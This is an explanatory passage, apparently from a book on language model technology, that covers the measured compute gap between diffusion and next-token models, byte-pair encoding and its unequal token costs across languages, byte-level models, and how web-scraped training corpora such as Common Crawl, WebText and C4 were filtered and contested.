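To write a six-word sentence, a diffusion model starts with six blanks and calculates probabilities for every position. A rule then determines which positions to fill, usually those where the model is most confident. The model might fill "The" and "ferry" on the first pass, "last" and "leaves" on the second, and "at nine" on the third. A next-token model would need six passes. But when a diffusion model fills two positions in the same pass, it chooses each word independently, so it can mix "at nine" with "in May" and produce "at May".

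The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. Openly available ones generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models of similar accuracy, and makers of commercial ones report up to ten times. Training on the text on both sides of each gap also helps diffusion models with facts stated in one direction. A next-token model that has read "The captain of the Aurora is Mary Holm" may be unable to name Mary Holm's ship. Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters that overcame this problem, which GPT-3 had failed to do with 175 billion.

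### The sixteen-fold gap

Nie and colleagues also estimated that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as next-word predictors to reach the same loss, a result that long discouraged developers from training diffusion models from scratch. They trained both kinds of model on the same text with five computing budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and tried several model sizes at each budget to estimate the lowest loss each method could reach. The ratio stayed roughly constant as the budget grew.

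In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues reproduced the result and reduced the ratio to 14 by training with a simpler loss. Two other types of diffusion model needed 23 and 32 times the computation.

The ratio seems very large partly because loss falls slowly with computation. For a next-token model in this range, doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 4 per cent. At the largest budget, the next-token loss was 2.44 and the diffusion loss was 2.90. A small error in measuring either loss would change the ratio greatly.

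The comparison had an error, or at least a mismatch, because the two kinds of model were scored differently. A next-token model writes in one order, so researchers can calculate the exact probability it gives to a text. A diffusion model can produce the same text in too many orders to add up. Nie and colleagues therefore used the standard substitute, an upper bound on the loss that averages over random orders.

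Suppose the model has only "at nine" left to fill in. It gives the two words a probability of 0.5 if it fills in "at" first and 0.1 if it fills in "nine" first. A consistent model would give the same probability both ways, but real ones do not. If the order is chosen at random, the true probability is the average, 0.3, and the loss is 1.20. The bound averages the two losses, 0.69 and 2.30, which gives 1.50. If the model always fills in "at" first in practice, its loss should be 0.69.

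Turok, Schiff and colleagues showed in *DUEL* (2026) how to calculate that last figure for a real model. Their method replays the writing process using the model's rule for choosing which blanks to fill, but fills them with the true words instead of the model's choices and adds up the losses. This is teacher forcing in the order the model uses. They rescored Nie and colleagues' models this way, filling in the blanks from left to right. At the largest budget, the loss fell from 2.90 to 2.83, which cut the ratio from 15.9 to 9.4.

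### The re-measurement of October 2026

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 new models to remeasure the gap. They scored these models in the order most diffusion models use, with the most confident predictions filled in first. They also tested two newer designs.

*Block diffusion* writes text in short blocks from left to right, but fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. Most large diffusion models now do this, with blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. Another design splits the network into an encoder that reads the finished text and a decoder that fills in the current block, which reduces the compute needed for each training step.

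The table shows how many times more computation each version needed than a next-token model with the same loss, measured at 10²⁰ operations.

| Diffusion model | Score | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage at once | Upper bound | 17.8 times |
| Whole passage at once | Exact | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | Exact | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, encoder and decoder | Exact | 7.8 times |
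| Blocks of 16, encoder and decoder | Exact | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8, encoder and decoder | Exact | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, encoder and decoder | Exact | 3.0 times |

The first two rows describe the same models, so they differ only because of the measure used. The old measure inflated the ratio by a factor of 1.4, but most of the gap was not a measurement error. (The corresponding factor for Turok and colleagues was 1.7, but they used a different filling order and different models.) Blocks of 32 tokens and the split network together account for another factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of 7.8 is a real disadvantage of diffusion at that block size.

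The bottom rows are harder to interpret because shrinking the blocks closes the gap partly by making a diffusion model more like a next-token model. With blocks of one token, it would be a next-token model, and with blocks of four, it can write at most four tokens per pass. Wang, He and colleagues take the benefit of blocks as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language, which would mean that next-token prediction won partly on merit.

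The 7.8-fold gap in training cost matters less the more a developer spends on running the model. If diffusion costs 7.8 times as much to train but writes 2.5 times as fast, it becomes cheaper overall once running the next-token model would cost more than about 11 times as much as training it. This assumes that both figures apply to the same model, which nobody has shown.

The study used one random seed and kept the training settings that Nie and colleagues had chosen. Its largest budgets are also tiny by commercial standards. At 10²⁰ operations, both kinds of model do no better than chance on some harder benchmarks. Wang, He and colleagues checked two of the block designs at three times the largest budget, and the gap in loss was almost exactly what they had predicted. One of the two senior authors, Volodymyr Kuleshov, helped invent the exact score, block diffusion and the split network,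 and co-wrote the report on Mercury, a commercial diffusion model. Outside replication would therefore be valuable, though the paper lists every model's loss, so others can check the calculations.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. In the new study, models with lower loss generally did better on benchmarks too. But the results were mixed when Sahoo and colleagues trained four larger models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. On a set of easy science questions, the next-token model scored 72.7 per cent and the best diffusion model, Duo, scored 53.4. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Duo scored 65.8 per cent and the next-token model 62.9, even though Duo had one of the worse ratios, at 23 times. However, all the models wrote from left to right, one token at a time, for the mathematics test, so Duo did not have diffusion's usual speed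 advantage.

### When text is scarce

All these measurements of the gap apply to training with plenty of fresh text. Wang, He and colleagues cite two groups, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The next-token models led at first, but the diffusion models eventually overtook them.

One likely reason is that a diffusion model has to predict a different set of hidden words each time it trains on a sentence. There are 63 ways to hide at least one word of "The last ferry leaves at nine". A next-token model predicts the same words from the same preceding text on every pass, so it has less left to learn and starts to memorise.

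Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, observed this pattern in a small experiment on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The next-token model's loss on unseen stories began to rise after about four and a half passes through the data, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped after six and a half. The two losses measure different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which model was better. The diffusion model was also nearly a third larger, which may partly explain its slower progress. The larger studies are stronger evidence, and they suggest that diffusion's extra computation could become worthwhile if developers run out of new text before computing power.

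## Subword tokens borrowed from data compression

Next-token and diffusion models both choose from a list of tokens, the *vocabulary*, which developers fix before training. IBM's list in the 1970s held 5,000 whole words. Most current models use pieces of words instead, and the method for splitting words comes from a 1994 program for compressing files.

### Whole words or single letters

The neural translation programs of 2015 typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words, since every extra word required more memory and computing time. They replaced any other word with an "unknown" marker, and developers used a bilingual dictionary to translate the missing words. This works badly for a language like German, which forms new words freely. A sewage treatment plant is an "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage", and no dictionary can list every such compound.

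A program that reads single letters hardly ever encounters an unknown symbol, but it has far more symbols to process than one that reads whole words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that the German half of its training data contained 100 million words, 1.75 million of them different, and 550 million characters. In a Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, the amount of computation grows faster than the length of the text because the network compares every position with every other. A text 5.5 times as long needs about 30 times as many comparisons.

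Sennrich and colleagues wanted something in between. They argued that a good translator can often work out an unfamiliar word from its parts. In a sample of 100 rare words from their German data, they found 56 compounds and 21 names.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Their method came from *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994), an article for C programmers. A *byte* is a unit of computer storage with 256 possible values. Gage's program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file, replaces it everywhere with a byte the file does not use, and repeats. ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD, where X stands for AB, and then XYYD, where Y stands for XC. The program compressed files slowly, but Gage valued it because the routine that unpacked them was fast, and small enough for machines with little memory. He found it "surprising" that the method worked as well as it did.

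Sennrich and colleagues started from letters instead of bytes and kept each merged pair as a new vocabulary entry. The developer chooses the number of merges, and no merge crosses a word boundary. Their example text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. In the table, a dot marks the end of a word.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | low | lower | newest | widest |
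|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w · | lo w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low · | low e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |

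When pairs tie, as three do at the first step, the software takes the one it found first. Five merges enlarge the vocabulary from 11 symbols to 16 and shorten the text from 95 symbols to 54. The software then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. "Lowest", which is not in the demonstration text, becomes "low" and "est·".

On the German data, byte-pair encoding produced 112 million tokens, only 12 per cent more than the number of words. Sennrich and colleagues also tried splitting compounds, applying hyphenation rules and using a program that looks for meaningful word parts, but each method left more than 200 unknown words in a test set.

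The improvement in translation was modest. From English to Russian, the BLEU score rose from 22.8 with a dictionary to 24.1 with byte-pair encoding. From English to German, it rose from 24.2 to 24.7, but a cruder method that kept the 50,000 most common words whole and cut the rest into pairs of letters scored 25.3. Sennrich and colleagues had seen differences of up to a point between models on their development data, so the German results do little to show which method is best. The gain was clearer on rare words, where a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 36.8 to 41.8 per cent for German.

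"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" called its vocabulary size "somewhat arbitrary" and suggested that later research might find a way to learn it, but it did not present byte-pair encoding itself as temporary. The method produced shorter sequences than letter pairs did and needed no separate list of whole words.

Byte pair encoding merges symbols by frequency, not meaning. "Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" describes a system that translated "health research institutes" into German as "Gesundheits", "forsch", "ungsinstitu" and "ten". The translation was correct, but two of the splits fall in linguistically odd places.

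### GPT-2 and the move to bytes

A vocabulary built from characters still has gaps, because a user may type one that the training text lacked, such as a new emoji. GPT-2 closed these gaps by starting from bytes, as Gage's algorithm had. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, represents every character as one to four bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 byte values can encode any text. Frequent strings still get their own tokens, and the tokenizer, the software that splits the text, encodes the rest byte by byte. *Byte-pair encoding*, an online encyclopedia entry, also lists RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa among the models that adopted this version.

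*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that byte-pair encoding and its byte-level variant now underlie most tokenizers, including all nine that the paper measures. A method tested on two translation tasks has become the standard way to feed text to general-purpose models.

### The same sentence at fifteen times the length

A tokenizer's vocabulary favors strings that are frequent in its training text, which is mostly English. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Companies charge by the token, more tokens take longer to process, and a model can take in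 only a limited number at once, so a Shan speaker would pay more, wait longer and fit less into a request.

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that speakers of many of the languages OpenAI supported paid too much and got poorer results. The poorer results may have causes other than tokenization, such as the small amount of text in those languages in the model's training data.

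Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for widely spoken languages, but not for every language. The table gives Arimbur and colleagues' token counts for four Indian languages, as multiples of the English count. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Sarvam is an Indian developer.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
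| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.8 |

Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service program handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. They assumed the chat lengths, but the ratio comes directly from the token counts. Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that even French needs 31 to 58 per cent more tokens than English on seven tokenizers widely used in 2026.

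Sarvam's results show that byte-pair encoding does not have to treat languages this unequally. Serval trained small tokenizers on European Parliament proceedings and varied only the share of French. French needed about 82 per cent more tokens than English when the training text contained no French, and 17 per cent more when a quarter of it was French. Raising the share to three quarters cut the French token count by another 2.3 per cent, but English then needed 3.8 per cent more. A commercial vocabulary has to cover dozens of languages and computer code, so the entries used for one are unavailable to the others.

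More balanced training text would not remove all of the difference between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on only one of 97 languages. The differences depended on vocabulary size and on how the software divided the text before merging, and choosing the best vocabulary size for each language reduced them considerably. Abandoning tokenizers would not make languages equal either. Petrov and colleagues found that a model reading raw bytes needs 3.9 times as many for Shan as for English, because UTF-8 uses three bytes for each Shan consonant or accent and one for an English letter.

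### Spelling, digits and stray tokens

If "ferry" is a single token, the model receives an entry number instead of letters and has to learn the spelling indirectly. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Byte Language Models* (2026), using word-manipulation exercises and models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The models that read bytes scored over 99 per cent at every size, while the subword models' scores rose from 70 per cent at the smallest size to 81 per cent at the largest. The weakness may be smaller in leading models, which are far larger, but they still receive tokens rather than letters.

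Tokenization can cause a similar problem with numbers. A tokenizer might keep "2026" whole because it is common but split "2031" into "20" and "31", which obscures how close the two numbers are. Some developers make tokenizers split digits into regular groups. Serval grouped them in threes, which saved tokens. It warned that this may harm arithmetic but had not tested the effect.

Tokens that a model rarely saw in training can cause strange failures. Developers usually train the tokenizer first, sometimes on different text from the model's. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's, it gets its own token, but the model learns very little about it. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from an online shop's software, while the common Japanese character for "say" takes three tokens. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins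 found that GPT models asked to repeat such rarely seen tokens often produced an unrelated word or an evasive reply.

Petrov and colleagues thought that GPT-4's tokenizer might have no such "glitch tokens". But developers still train tokenizers separately from models, so new glitch tokens can appear. Old ones can also carry over from one model to the next. DeepSeek's V4.1 has the same vocabulary as V3, apart from some special markers, so it keeps any useless entries V3 had.

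### Models that read bytes

The obvious alternative is to let the network read bytes and find its own units. ByT5, a 2021 version of Google's T5, did this directly and accepted the longer sequences. Later designs group the bytes inside the network. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, describe how this works in the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Meta introduced in December 2024:

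1. The software estimates how uncertain the next byte is at each point in the text. After "The last fer", the next letter is easy to guess, but after "The last " it is not.
2. Wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a new group of bytes, or *patch*, begins.
3. A small encoder turns each patch into one list of numbers.
4. The large main network processes the patches, so it has far fewer positions to compare than if it read every byte.
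5. A small decoder turns the result back into predictions of single bytes.

H-Net, from 2025, learns where to divide the text as it learns the rest of its parameters. BLT's developers compared it with subword models using equal computation, with up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text, and reported that BLT could match their performance.

Plain byte models do worse than subword models. Researchers compare the two in *bits per byte*, the loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a byte model needed 7.9 times as much computation as a subword model to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. It predicted that the two would perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 4 per cent of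 what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For diffusion models the predicted figure was much higher, at 4 × 10²⁶, probably because hiding random bytes breaks up the words a model would otherwise recognise.

Limisiewicz and colleagues' results make early parity look doubtful. They trained models on letters, on ordinary byte-pair tokens and on SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. The table shows the best bits per byte at two computing budgets. The "reduced" tokenizer has 90 per cent of its vocabulary disabled, so it splits text into smaller pieces.

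| Units | Bytes per token | 10²⁰ operations | 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1.01 | 1.052 | 0.903 |
| Byte-pair encoding, reduced | 3.71 | 0.955 | 0.847 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 4.57 | 0.946 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.953 | 0.858 |

Interpolating between their results suggests that the letter models needed about 8 times as much computation as the ordinary byte-pair models at the smaller budget and about 6 times as much at the larger one. The gap narrowed much more slowly than Lee and colleagues found for bytes, which are nearly the same as letters in English. The two groups used different training text and tokenizers, and neither went beyond about 2 × 10²¹ operations.

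The table also suggests that byte-pair encoding came close to the best token length by accident. In about 1,000 BLT models, Limisiewicz and colleagues found an optimum of 3.7 bytes per patch at 10²⁰ operations and 3.3 at the larger budget. If that trend continues, large models should use shorter tokens than they usually do, although shorter tokens make a model more expensive to run. Anthropic's latest tokenizer may be an example. Serval counted 84,000 tokens for an English text that the other tokenizers split into 52,000 to 54,000, but we can't tell from the count why Anthropic chose it.

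Two further comparisons from late 2026 found subwords more efficient. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that byte models did better at an equal number of parameters, because they do more computation on the same text, but that subword models always did better at equal computation. This held even with two additions to the byte models' training that helped them more than they helped subword models. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models with about 350 million parameters on identical text, one reading fixed groups of four bytes and the other byte-pair tokens. The byte-pair model did better by 4.9 per cent on prose and 9.3 per cent on code, but scored 40 per cent on a test of handling characters, compared with 54 per cent for the byte model.

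That comparison used only one pair of models, and the paper also showed how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Its byte-pair model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code, but 0.843 on passages longer than those it had trained on, a score that would have made the byte model look better.

Byte models also seem to form something like tokens internally. When Wang, Luo and colleagues had a byte model copy a string of words without spaces, its middle layers drew repeatedly on a few positions near the ends of the words. This is evidence that grouping letters is useful, and a tokenizer does it in advance with very little computation.

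### The cost of changing a tokenizer

Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult because the model's first layer stores a learned list of numbers for every vocabulary entry, and its last layer gives every entry a probability. If entry 5,000 changes from "ferry" to "ing", what the model learned about that entry is wrong. The developer has to retrain at least those lists, and the rest of the network was trained only on text split the old way. Adding entries is easier but achieves less. When Serval added 24,269 French entries to the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, the extra tokens needed to encode French text fell only from 56 to 43 per cent, before any retraining of the model.

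Developers therefore tend to keep a vocabulary once they have it. Mistral's 2026 models split text the same way its older Nemo model did, and Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built on a Mistral model, inherited the same tokenizer, which handles Odia poorly. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) objects to this habit.

Lock-in is a weaker explanation for the survival of byte-pair encoding itself. OpenAI changed its vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Anthropic has changed its own since Claude Haiku 4.5. A new model trained from scratch has to learn every vocabulary entry anyway, so its developer could switch to bytes at the same time. The developer would still have to adapt its software and per-token prices, but byte-pair encoding's measured advantage at equal computation is reason enough to keep it. That advantage is a weaker argument against BLT and H-Net than against plain byte models, because BLT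 and H-Net still group bytes but drop the fixed vocabulary.

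## Text scraped from the web

A tokenizer can split any text, so developers could train their models on any text they could get. For a long time they could get little, and until about 2000 researchers usually worked with collections that somebody had planned, paid for or annotated by hand. Since 2019, developers have trained most large language models mainly on web pages they copied without asking the people who wrote them.

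### Collections built on purpose

In the 1960s Henry Kučera and Nelson Francis of Brown University assembled the Brown Corpus as a representative sample of American English printed in 1961. It contains 500 excerpts of about 2,000 words each, drawn from fifteen kinds of writing, from news reports to romance fiction. The Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and others began at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1980s, cost more to make because people marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. Its best-known part is about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

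Jelinek's group at IBM also wanted annotated text, but was less particular about it. Jelinek recalled that the group wanted "quantity, possibly at some expense of quality" in the treebank it commissioned from Lancaster. It preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators and expected the annotators' mistakes to cancel out. For its translation research, the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which already existed in both English and French.

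In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA for an American counterpart to the British National Corpus, a large collection then being planned. He thought IBM was the wrong place to host it, because the owners of good text would charge such a rich company "immoderate sums" for the rights. A university seemed safer, and the Linguistic Data Consortium opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. It still distributes text and recordings to researchers under licence.

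### The case for quantity

By 2001 there were hundreds of billions of words online, yet researchers still compared most methods on a million words or fewer. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) trained several methods on up to a billion words for one small task, choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples, because edited text nearly always contains the right word already. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, which suggested that a research group might gain more by collecting text than by refining its algorithm.

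"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" acknowledged that having ready-made labels was lucky and that most tasks would lack them. Next-word prediction later removed that limitation, because the next word in any text serves as the label.

Google had the most text. In 2006 it released, through the Linguistic Data Consortium, counts of word sequences up to five words long from about a trillion words of web pages. A year later its translation researchers described a method for using such counts, which they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing from the counts, the software drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its frequency by 0.4. In the ferry company's e-mails, "midnight" never follows "leaves at" but follows 2 per cent of the uses of "at", so it scores 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008. The scores do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. The researchers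 chose the name when they thought such a simple method could not work, but with enough text the method performed nearly as well as the best smoothing method available.

### BookCorpus and Common Crawl

BookCorpus and Wikipedia became standard training data, though both were made for other purposes. In 2015, researchers built BookCorpus by copying about 11,000 free e-books from the self-publishing site Smashwords for a project that matched films with the books they were based on. GPT-1 and BERT were both trained on it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* notes that many later projects used BookCorpus together with Wikipedia because BERT had. In 2021, Bandy and Vincent found that BookCorpus contained only 7,185 different books, many with notices that restricted copying.

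Common Crawl is a very large archive of web pages. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007 worried that the company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and he wanted researchers and small firms to have the same kind of data. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, reports that the organisation deliberately leaves most filtering to its users, since someone studying hate speech, for example, needs pages that contain it.

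The archive is a sample of the web, and a skewed one. Since 2017 each crawl has covered three to five billion addresses, and Common Crawl's software favours sites with a high *harmonic centrality*. To calculate it, the software takes every other site from which a chain of links leads to the site in question and adds up 1 divided by the number of links in the shortest chain:

centrality = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + 1/d₃ + …

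If ten sites link directly to a ferry company's site and 40 others are two links away, those 50 sites add 10 + 40/2 = 30 to its score. An island newsletter that nobody links to scores zero, and the crawler is unlikely to find it. Common Crawl chose this measure because it resists spam better than the alternatives. That is sensible for a crawler, but the score is a poor guide to whether a page is worth learning from. The main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive was "very, very small" compared with the whole web.

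Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used some version of Common Crawl, which had one employee for most of that time. Most of the models' developers used a version that someone else had filtered. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Reviewers had demanded BLEU scores for the same reason.

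### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted varied text for GPT-2 so that it would pick up many tasks. They considered Common Crawl but found too much of it unintelligible, and paying people to sort the pages would have been "exceptionally expensive". "As a starting point", they instead collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three *karma*, roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against it. They took this score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about eight million documents.

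The wording shows that OpenAI saw the rule as a stopgap. A year later the company used WebText to judge other text. For GPT-3, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, it returned to Common Crawl and kept the pages that most resembled a set of trusted sources. OpenAI trained a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell those sources, which included WebText, from ordinary crawled pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and the software then kept the page with this probability:

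P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

The developer chooses α, and a higher value makes the filter stricter. OpenAI used 9, which keeps 42 per cent of pages that score 0.9, 2.6 per cent of those that score 0.5 and 0.2 per cent of those that score zero. Because selection is partly random, a few pages unlike anything in the trusted sources get through.

The research group EleutherAI copied the method for its public collection, *The Pile* (2021), using only pages chosen by Reddit votes as examples of good text. It set α to 3 because that cut the Common Crawl portion to the size it needed. Many other developers then used *The Pile*, so Reddit votes from before 2020 helped determine what text several companies' models were trained on.

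*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text, with α set between 1 and 8, and found that aggressive filtering could make them worse at a wide range of tasks.

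*DataComp-LM* (2024) was the first proper test of which sources to trust as examples of good text. It fixes the model and the training method and lets researchers change only the data. The paper reports filtering the same crawl with classifiers trained on different examples of good text, keeping the top 10 per cent each time, and training models of 7 billion parameters on the results. The models were scored on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Pages chosen by Reddit votes gave the worst result, 34.7. Wikipedia gave 35.7 and an imitation of GPT-3's mixture gave 37.5. The best result, 41.0, came from a new set of examples that still relied partly on Reddit votes. It combined instructions and answers, mostly written by a language model, with highly rated posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

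### What C4's word list removed

To train T5, the model that learned to fill in missing spans, Google cleaned one month of Common Crawl, from April 2019, with a few simple rules. The result was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. The software kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and it deleted lines that mentioned Javascript, because many were warnings to switch it on. It removed whole pages if they contained a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code, or had fewer than five sentences, which would have excluded a ferry timetable.

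These rules improved the models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* reports that skipping them lowered the score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, from 71.4 to 68.0. But that experiment tested all the rules together, so it doesn't show whether the most contested one, a list of banned words, helped.

The software that produced C4 deleted any page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine, where it stopped rude words from appearing as automatic suggestions. That use is harmless because a user can still type the word. The C4 software, however, would delete a page about telling the sex of a puffin, because "sex" is on the list.

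Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the word blocklist. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, which was 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. The deleted documents were about three times as long as the rest, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

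The list also removed 42 per cent of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those it labelled white-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may often mislabel web pages, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. African American English made up only 0.07 per cent of the finished C4, though by the same figures its share would have been about 0.11 per cent even without the list. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, in the crawl and perhaps the other rules.

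Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists at all, but by then the list had spread. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) shows that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, kept both the word list and the rule about Javascript. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), mC4's makers adapted the list for languages where it removed more than a tenth of the documents. RefinedWeb, a later collection from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, replaced the word list with a blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses. According to Baack, the University of Toulouse had compiled most of that blocklist to control internet use in schools.

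### How much the extra text helped

The strongest defence of scraping, that nothing else supplied enough text, did not yet hold in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* compared C4 with smaller collections, using models that each trained on 34 billion tokens. The model trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus (20 gigabytes) scored 73.2 on SuperGLUE, while the one trained on C4 (745 gigabytes) scored 71.4. Nearly all of that lead came from one reading test based largely on fiction, which BookCorpus contains. A model trained on a collection built from Reddit links matched the C4 score with a fortieth of the text.

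The researchers also trained models repeatedly on small pieces of C4. Training on about 537 million tokens repeated 64 times gave a SuperGLUE score of 72.0, no worse than training without repetition, but the score dropped to 59.3 with 8 million tokens repeated 4,096 times. They still recommended large collections, partly because bigger models might memorise repeated text sooner and partly because more text was "cheap and easy" to get.

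GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl supplied 82 per cent of the tokens OpenAI collected but only 60 per cent of those used in training, because OpenAI drew more often on sources it thought better. The other sources, WebText's successor, two sets of books and Wikipedia, came to 89 billion tokens, and much of that text also came from the internet. OpenAI could have reached 300 billion without Common Crawl by going through the other sources 3.4 times, which is how often it used Wikipedia anyway. The model might have been worse, though, because Common Crawl added variety as well as bulk.

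Later evidence favours the crawl if developers filter it well. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) argued that web pages alone could beat collections that mixed in hand-picked sources. *DataComp-LM* supports this with a test on 22 tasks, in which RefinedWeb scored 36.9 and two collections that added sources such as Wikipedia scored 35.0 and 35.3. In a separate experiment with smaller models, replacing a third of C4 with text from Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9. Doing the same to the best-filtered crawl lowered its score from 31.1 to 29.9, so the hand-picked sources had apparently been making up for poor filtering.

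### Consent withdrawn

Website owners can ask crawlers to avoid certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The convention dates from the 1990s, when the main crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent readers to the sites in return. Many owners became less willing to allow crawling when they learned that companies were training models on their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and another large collection. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5 per cent of the text in C4 and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

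These figures measure what site owners want, which may differ from what the writers on those sites want. A robots.txt file is only a request. It has no effect on copies that already exist, so anybody can still download the 2019 version of C4. The new restrictions therefore most affect newcomers who respect them, the kind of user Elbaz founded Common Crawl for.

### Copyright in court

American developers rely on *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. *The Fair Use Triangle* (2025), a tally by the lawsuit-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted three US rulings on AI training in 2025, two for fair use and one against.

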